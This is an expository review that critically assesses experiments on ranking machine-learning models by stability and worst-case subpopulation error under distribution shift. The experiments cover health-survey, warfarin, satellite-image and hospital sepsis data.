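Namkoong and colleagues used data from low-income respondents to the US National Health Interview Survey. Their models predict whether a person visited a doctor's office in the two weeks before the interview. The 396 covariates cover demographics, earnings, enrolment in government insurance programmes, medical history and existing conditions. A government could use such predictions to direct help with access to care, and an insurer could use them to judge demand before entering a new market.

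Working as an analyst could have in 2015, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model from the LightGBM software package. They chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation and counted a predicted probability above 50% as a yes. Their text announces ten core covariates for Z, though their table lists nine:

- sex, years of education, and whether the person's health is excellent;
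- weekly working hours, whether the person is looking for work, and whether they are retired;
- enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes;
- the number of overnight hospital visits, and the number of home visits by health professionals in two weeks.

They then followed the four-way split described earlier. The threshold was an error rate of 44.064%, about three times LightGBM's test error.

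| Model | Test error | Joint stability | Stability, core covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

The joint stabilities follow from the test errors by the formula for 0-1 loss, so LightGBM ranks first, but the models hardly differ. Conditioning on the core covariates puts LightGBM last, 0.33 below the logistic regression. The models make almost the same number of errors in total, so the reversal comes from how each model's errors vary with the core covariates. By the earlier rule for converting a stability into a share of people, LightGBM's error rate stays below the threshold in any subpopulation defined by Z that contains more than 53% of people. The figure is 49% for the random forest and 38% for the logistic regression.

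LightGBM was also the least stable model at the other thresholds Namkoong and colleagues plotted, from about 28% to 50%. They call its stability "significantly worse", but they give single values from one random split, with no intervals, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference is noise. In the earlier example of model C, an estimate from 500 cases had an interval of ± 0.41, which is wider than any gap in the table. With 10,000 cases the interval was still ± 0.09, and the random forest leads LightGBM by only 0.07. Comparing the models on the same people would narrow the intervals somewhat.

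### The health survey from 2016 to 2018

The random forest and the logistic regression kept their accuracy in later years, while LightGBM's fell substantially. Namkoong and colleagues plot the later accuracies but don't give the figures. Their axis runs from 20% to 80%, which suggests that LightGBM's accuracy fell below 50%. It fell partly because the model's predicted probabilities changed drastically from one year to the next while the cut-off stayed at 50%. But LightGBM's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also lower than the other models'. The plotted AUROC range is only 0.66 to 0.76, so LightGBM lost much less of its ability to rank people than of its ability to classify them.

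They trace the failure to LightGBM relying too heavily on home visits by health professionals, a variable whose distribution shifted a great deal over time. Since home visits were among the core covariates, the auxiliary model had the information needed to detect this weakness.

It is less clear that the failure was the kind of shift that stability measures. If LightGBM's error rate did rise above 44%, and its estimated stability was about right, then either the mix of core covariates shifted by a divergence of at least 0.64, or the model's error changed among people with the same core covariates. A divergence of 0.64 is about as large as a group growing from 10% of the population to 55%, which would be a remarkable change for a national survey within a year or so. The calculation assumes that the second kind of change can't happen, but a new way of recording home visits, for example, could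 cause it. Namkoong and colleagues don't say what caused the shift.

They could have distinguished between the two explanations with the data they had. Averaging the estimated conditional risk over the 2016 respondents gives the error rate that the change in mix alone would produce. If that average was close to LightGBM's actual error rate, the measure would have identified the weakness for the right reason. If it stayed near 15%, heavy reliance on one variable would explain both the low stability and the later failure, but the calculation would not have described what happened.

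The stability ranking was less accurate for the other two models. The logistic regression's stability was 0.26 higher than the random forest's, a large gap, yet the two performed alike in later years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The random forest's stability was only 0.07 above LightGBM's, so someone who took these numbers at face value in 2015 would have grouped it with LightGBM, which was about to fail.

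### A different list of core covariates

In the 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues begin with a different Z. It drops Medicaid enrolment and retirement from the original nine covariates and adds nine others, including months without insurance, months worked in the past year, and whether the person received care ten or more times in twelve months. LightGBM is again the least stable model at every threshold they plot. They now use the original list later in the paper to illustrate the method's limits, and they raise the unwarranted gap between the logistic regression and the random forest only there.

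LightGBM ranked last under both lists, which makes that result more credible, though both lists include home visits. The order of the other two models is less credible because the revision attributes it to the choice of list. The researchers already knew the results from 2016 to 2018 when they put the new list first, so its better agreement with those years can't count as a successful forecast. They give no reason for either list beyond concreteness, and they leave a principled way of choosing Z to future research. An analyst in 2015 would have had to choose a list without knowing which would work better.

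The revision also shows that the finding doesn't depend on using stability as the measure. LightGBM was also the weak model by worst-case subpopulation error and by worst-case error within a KL radius, both computed from the conditional error rates. As noted earlier, the order of LightGBM and the logistic regression reversed with the raw cross-entropy losses. Choosing a suitable loss and conditioning it on Z seems to have mattered more than choosing among these related measures.

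### Warfarin doses

The dose of warfarin that patients need varies by as much as a factor of ten, and doctors traditionally find the right dose by trial and error. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients for whom clinicians had found the right dose this way. The covariates include demographics, genetic markers, other medication, existing conditions and the reason for treatment. Earlier research on these data found that linear regression predicted doses better on average than several more complicated methods. Li and colleagues asked whether this was also true for the patients whose doses the models predict worst.

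The researchers compared linear regression, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), a random forest and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. They let every covariate shift, reasoning that a dosing model should work for all patients whatever their characteristics, and computed the worst-case error for subgroups as small as 5% of patients.

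The linear regression's loss was close to that of the other three models at every share. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer it, since it is the simplest and easiest to interpret. But all four models did badly at the smallest share, the worst twentieth of patients, where the average loss was up to six times the loss over all patients. At six times, that group accounts for 30% of the total squared error, and its root-mean-square error is about two and a half times the overall one.

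The similarity between the models is hard to interpret. With 4,788 patients, the worst 5% is about 240 people, and the auxiliary model has to find them using all the covariates at once. If it merged groups, it could hide real differences between the models. The experiment also includes no patients from a later period or another source, so it did not test whether the similarity would persist in new data.

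### Satellite images

Li and colleagues did check their other comparison against later data. The models classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. They trained the models on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, estimated the worst-case errors on another 11,483 images from the same years, then measured performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They reported results for Africa separately because every model had its lowest accuracy there.

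Three of the four models were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these had the same DenseNet architecture, but one used ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) and the other used invariant risk minimization (IRM), which adds a penalty meant to discourage reliance on features whose relation to the outcome changes between settings. The third was a DPN-68 network. The fourth model was based on CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. This model averages the weights of the original CLIP network and a version fine-tuned on satellite images, a method called WiSE-FT. Li and colleagues weighted the average so that the model's accuracy on the old images matched the others'.

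| Model | Accuracy, old images | Loss, old images | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa | Loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average cross-entropy loss on the old images. CLIP had the lowest worst-case error, and its advantage grew as the share became smaller. On the later images, CLIP had the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, both overall and in Africa. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on the old images predicts later accuracy very well across a wide range of models on these data, but it can't distinguish between models that are equally accurate on the old images.

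Li and colleagues tried several choices of Z. The main one contained each image's longitude, latitude, region, year and cloud cover, and a second added the true category. Adding the category made the worst-case loss much higher for every model, because some categories are far harder than others. CLIP kept its lead in both cases, and it also kept a large lead when Z contained only region, year and category. Encoding the category names with CLIP's own text encoder did not change the order of the models. The later images include many African homes of a kind less prominent in the old data. The measure covers changes in the mix of regions and categories when Z includes both, provided the old data contain some such images.

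A repeat of the comparison paired each of two older networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with a version of CLIP that had about the same accuracy and loss on the old images.

| Model | Loss, old images | Worst-case loss, share of 10% | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 40% |
| CLIP, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 48% |
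| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 45% |

In both pairs, the model with the lower worst-case loss also did better on the later images, but the worst-case loss predicted the size of the difference poorly. VGG-11's worst-case loss was 2.53 higher than that of the other model in its pair, while the gap on the later images was 0.60. The two gaps need not match, because the later images were not the worst tenth of the old ones.

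These results are weaker than they look because Li and colleagues rescaled CLIP's predicted probabilities before the comparison. CLIP's average loss on the old images was originally 1.6, well below the 2.4 to 2.8 of the three models in the first comparison. To avoid giving CLIP a head start, they rescaled the probabilities until its average loss matched the highest of the three. Without the rescaling, average loss on the old images would also have picked CLIP, so the analyst would not have needed a worst-case measure.

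The rescaling probably also lowered CLIP's worst-case loss relative to its average. Rescaling can raise a model's average cross-entropy either by making the model more confident, which increases the loss on its mistakes, or by flattening its probabilities toward an equal chance for all 62 categories, which moves the loss on every image toward log 62, or 4.13. CLIP's results on the African images suggest flattening. Its accuracy there was 38% instead of 61%, yet its loss rose only from 2.78 to 3.08. If the loss had come mainly from confident mistakes, it would have risen roughly in proportion to the error rate, to about 4.4. A flattened model has few very large losses, so the loss on its worst groups is not much higher than its average, even if it often misclassifies them.

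Accuracy provides a fairer check, because rescaling doesn't change which category a model ranks first. CLIP was ahead by 3 to 5 points on the later images and by 5 to 7 points in Africa, so it was the better model after the shift. It is uncertain whether CLIP would still have done better on the worst-case measure without the rescaling. Li and colleagues leave a thorough study of the error rate to future work. They do note that the auxiliary model underestimated the most extreme losses, and did so more for the ImageNet models, so CLIP's true advantage in worst-case loss was probably larger than estimated.

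Li and colleagues included a CLIP-based model because earlier work had shown that such models do well on this dataset. The experiment therefore shows that the measure agreed with a known difference in robustness, which is weaker evidence than finding an unknown one would have been.

### Sepsis diagnosis at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a different claim, that the worst-case error can predict how well one model will do at another hospital. Their data cover four years and 278,947 visits to the emergency department of Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. The models use 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The researchers set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation, held demographics and disease status fixed, and let only the ordering of a laboratory test change.

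Hospital B, in the same network, had similar patients, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. As described earlier, the worst subpopulation at Hospital A has the same 23% testing rate when it makes up a 0.39 share of the patients. That subpopulation contains about four fifths of Hospital A's tested patients (0.39 × 23% is 9%, out of 11%). The model's accuracy in this subpopulation, estimated from Hospital A's data alone, should be a lower limit for its accuracy at Hospital B.

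Actual accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A, roughly equal to the estimated worst case, and well within the estimate's 95% interval. This is the only one of the four experiments that compares predicted and observed performance, and the prediction was good. But it is a single comparison and an easy test. The researchers say that doubling the ordering rate reduced performance only slightly, so a forecast of no change would also have been nearly right. They also used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the share, and an analyst may not have that rate in advance. The theory implies only that actual accuracy should be at least as high as the worst case. Near equality could mean that Hospital B's doctors order tests in almost the most damaging way, or that something else about the hospital also lowered accuracy.

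The two models compared were random forests trained on the same data, one in the standard way and one with a method designed to withstand changes in test ordering. The shift-robust model did increasingly better relative to the standard one as the share fell, but the difference was statistically significant only at shares of 0.1 or less. The test at Hospital B used the standard model, so it doesn't show whether the shift-robust one would have done better there. Testing both there probably wouldn't have settled the question, since the two models were not significantly different at a share of 0.39.

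Accuracy is also a poor measure when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate, and because the method keeps the proportion of sepsis patients fixed, it would get the same score at every share and look perfectly robust. A loss that penalizes a missed case more than a false alarm would be better.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the worst subpopulations in two ways that don't depend on ranking similar models. First, they compared the standard model with qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians use to spot patients who are getting worse. The model was significantly more accurate at every share, even on the subpopulations where it did worst. Second, they looked at who was in those subpopulations. As the share fell, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test weakened. They concluded that the model would lose accuracy at hospitals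 that test widely instead of selectively. A hospital could check whether this applies to its own testing practice.

### Other comparisons on real data

Blanchet and colleagues applied their version of stability, which also allows corrupted values, to the Californian income data described earlier, data on public health insurance in California, and records of 6,882 Covid-19 patients in Brazil. For each kind of change, the models trained to resist it were again the most stable. Blanchet and colleagues didn't test this ranking on data from a later year or another place.

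They did check a related result against present data. When they allowed corruption in one feature at a time, the income models were especially sensitive to the feature that records whether a person is American Indian. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% in the racial group where it was least accurate. Training the network to withstand changes in the American Indian feature alone raised accuracy in that group more than training it to withstand changes in all the racial features. The measure was therefore useful for improving the model, though a breakdown of accuracy by race would also have revealed the weakness.

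How much an analyst can gain by selecting on worst-case performance is a separate question, and Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, give a discouraging answer for hospital records. They used three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, and predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They divided patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. Against standard training they set four alternatives:

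- a separate model for each group;
- balanced sampling of the groups;
- choosing the model with the best performance in its worst group;
- training directly for the worst group.

With few exceptions, these alternatives did not improve on standard training, whether overall, in the worst group or in each group separately. In the task that Pfohl and colleagues report most fully, choosing models by the worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007, mostly left each group's AUROC unchanged, and made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall. They suggest that further gains may have to come from more data or less noisy prediction problems.

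The study used a few fixed groups and tested on patients from the same databases, so it doesn't test stability under a shift. It does suggest that selection by a worst-case measure, which can only pick the best of the available models, is likely to help when the candidates differ substantially. Most of the study's candidates were variants of the same models trained on the same records, so they differed little. In the satellite experiment, the best model was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images than the others.

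More recently, Ulichney and Coston tested the case in which the new covariate distribution is known. In experiments with eICU, a database of intensive-care records, their estimates followed the true loss more closely than those from methods that correct only for the shift or only for the selective recording of outcomes. They were also more accurate than estimates from plug-in methods that address both. These results support using conditional risk when the new distribution is known, but the experiments didn't test whether stability ranks models correctly when it is unknown.

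### How many rankings held

Two of the four main experiments, on the health survey and the satellite images, compared a ranking of models with their performance on real shifted data. CLIP's first place in the satellite ranking held, but the health survey ranking held only in part. Together, the two experiments compared eight pairs of models, three from the health survey and five from the satellite images (CLIP against each of its three rivals, and two other pairs). Seven of the eight results matched the measure. The exception was the logistic regression and the random forest, which differed widely in stability but performed alike on the shifted data.

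The count of seven out of eight overstates the evidence, because the pairs aren't independent. Both successes in the health survey come from the failure of one model, LightGBM, and all five in the satellite data come from the strength of CLIP. Hongseok Namkoong co-wrote both studies, and no independent group appears to have repeated either. The warfarin comparison, the two sepsis models and the rankings of Blanchet and colleagues have had no such check.
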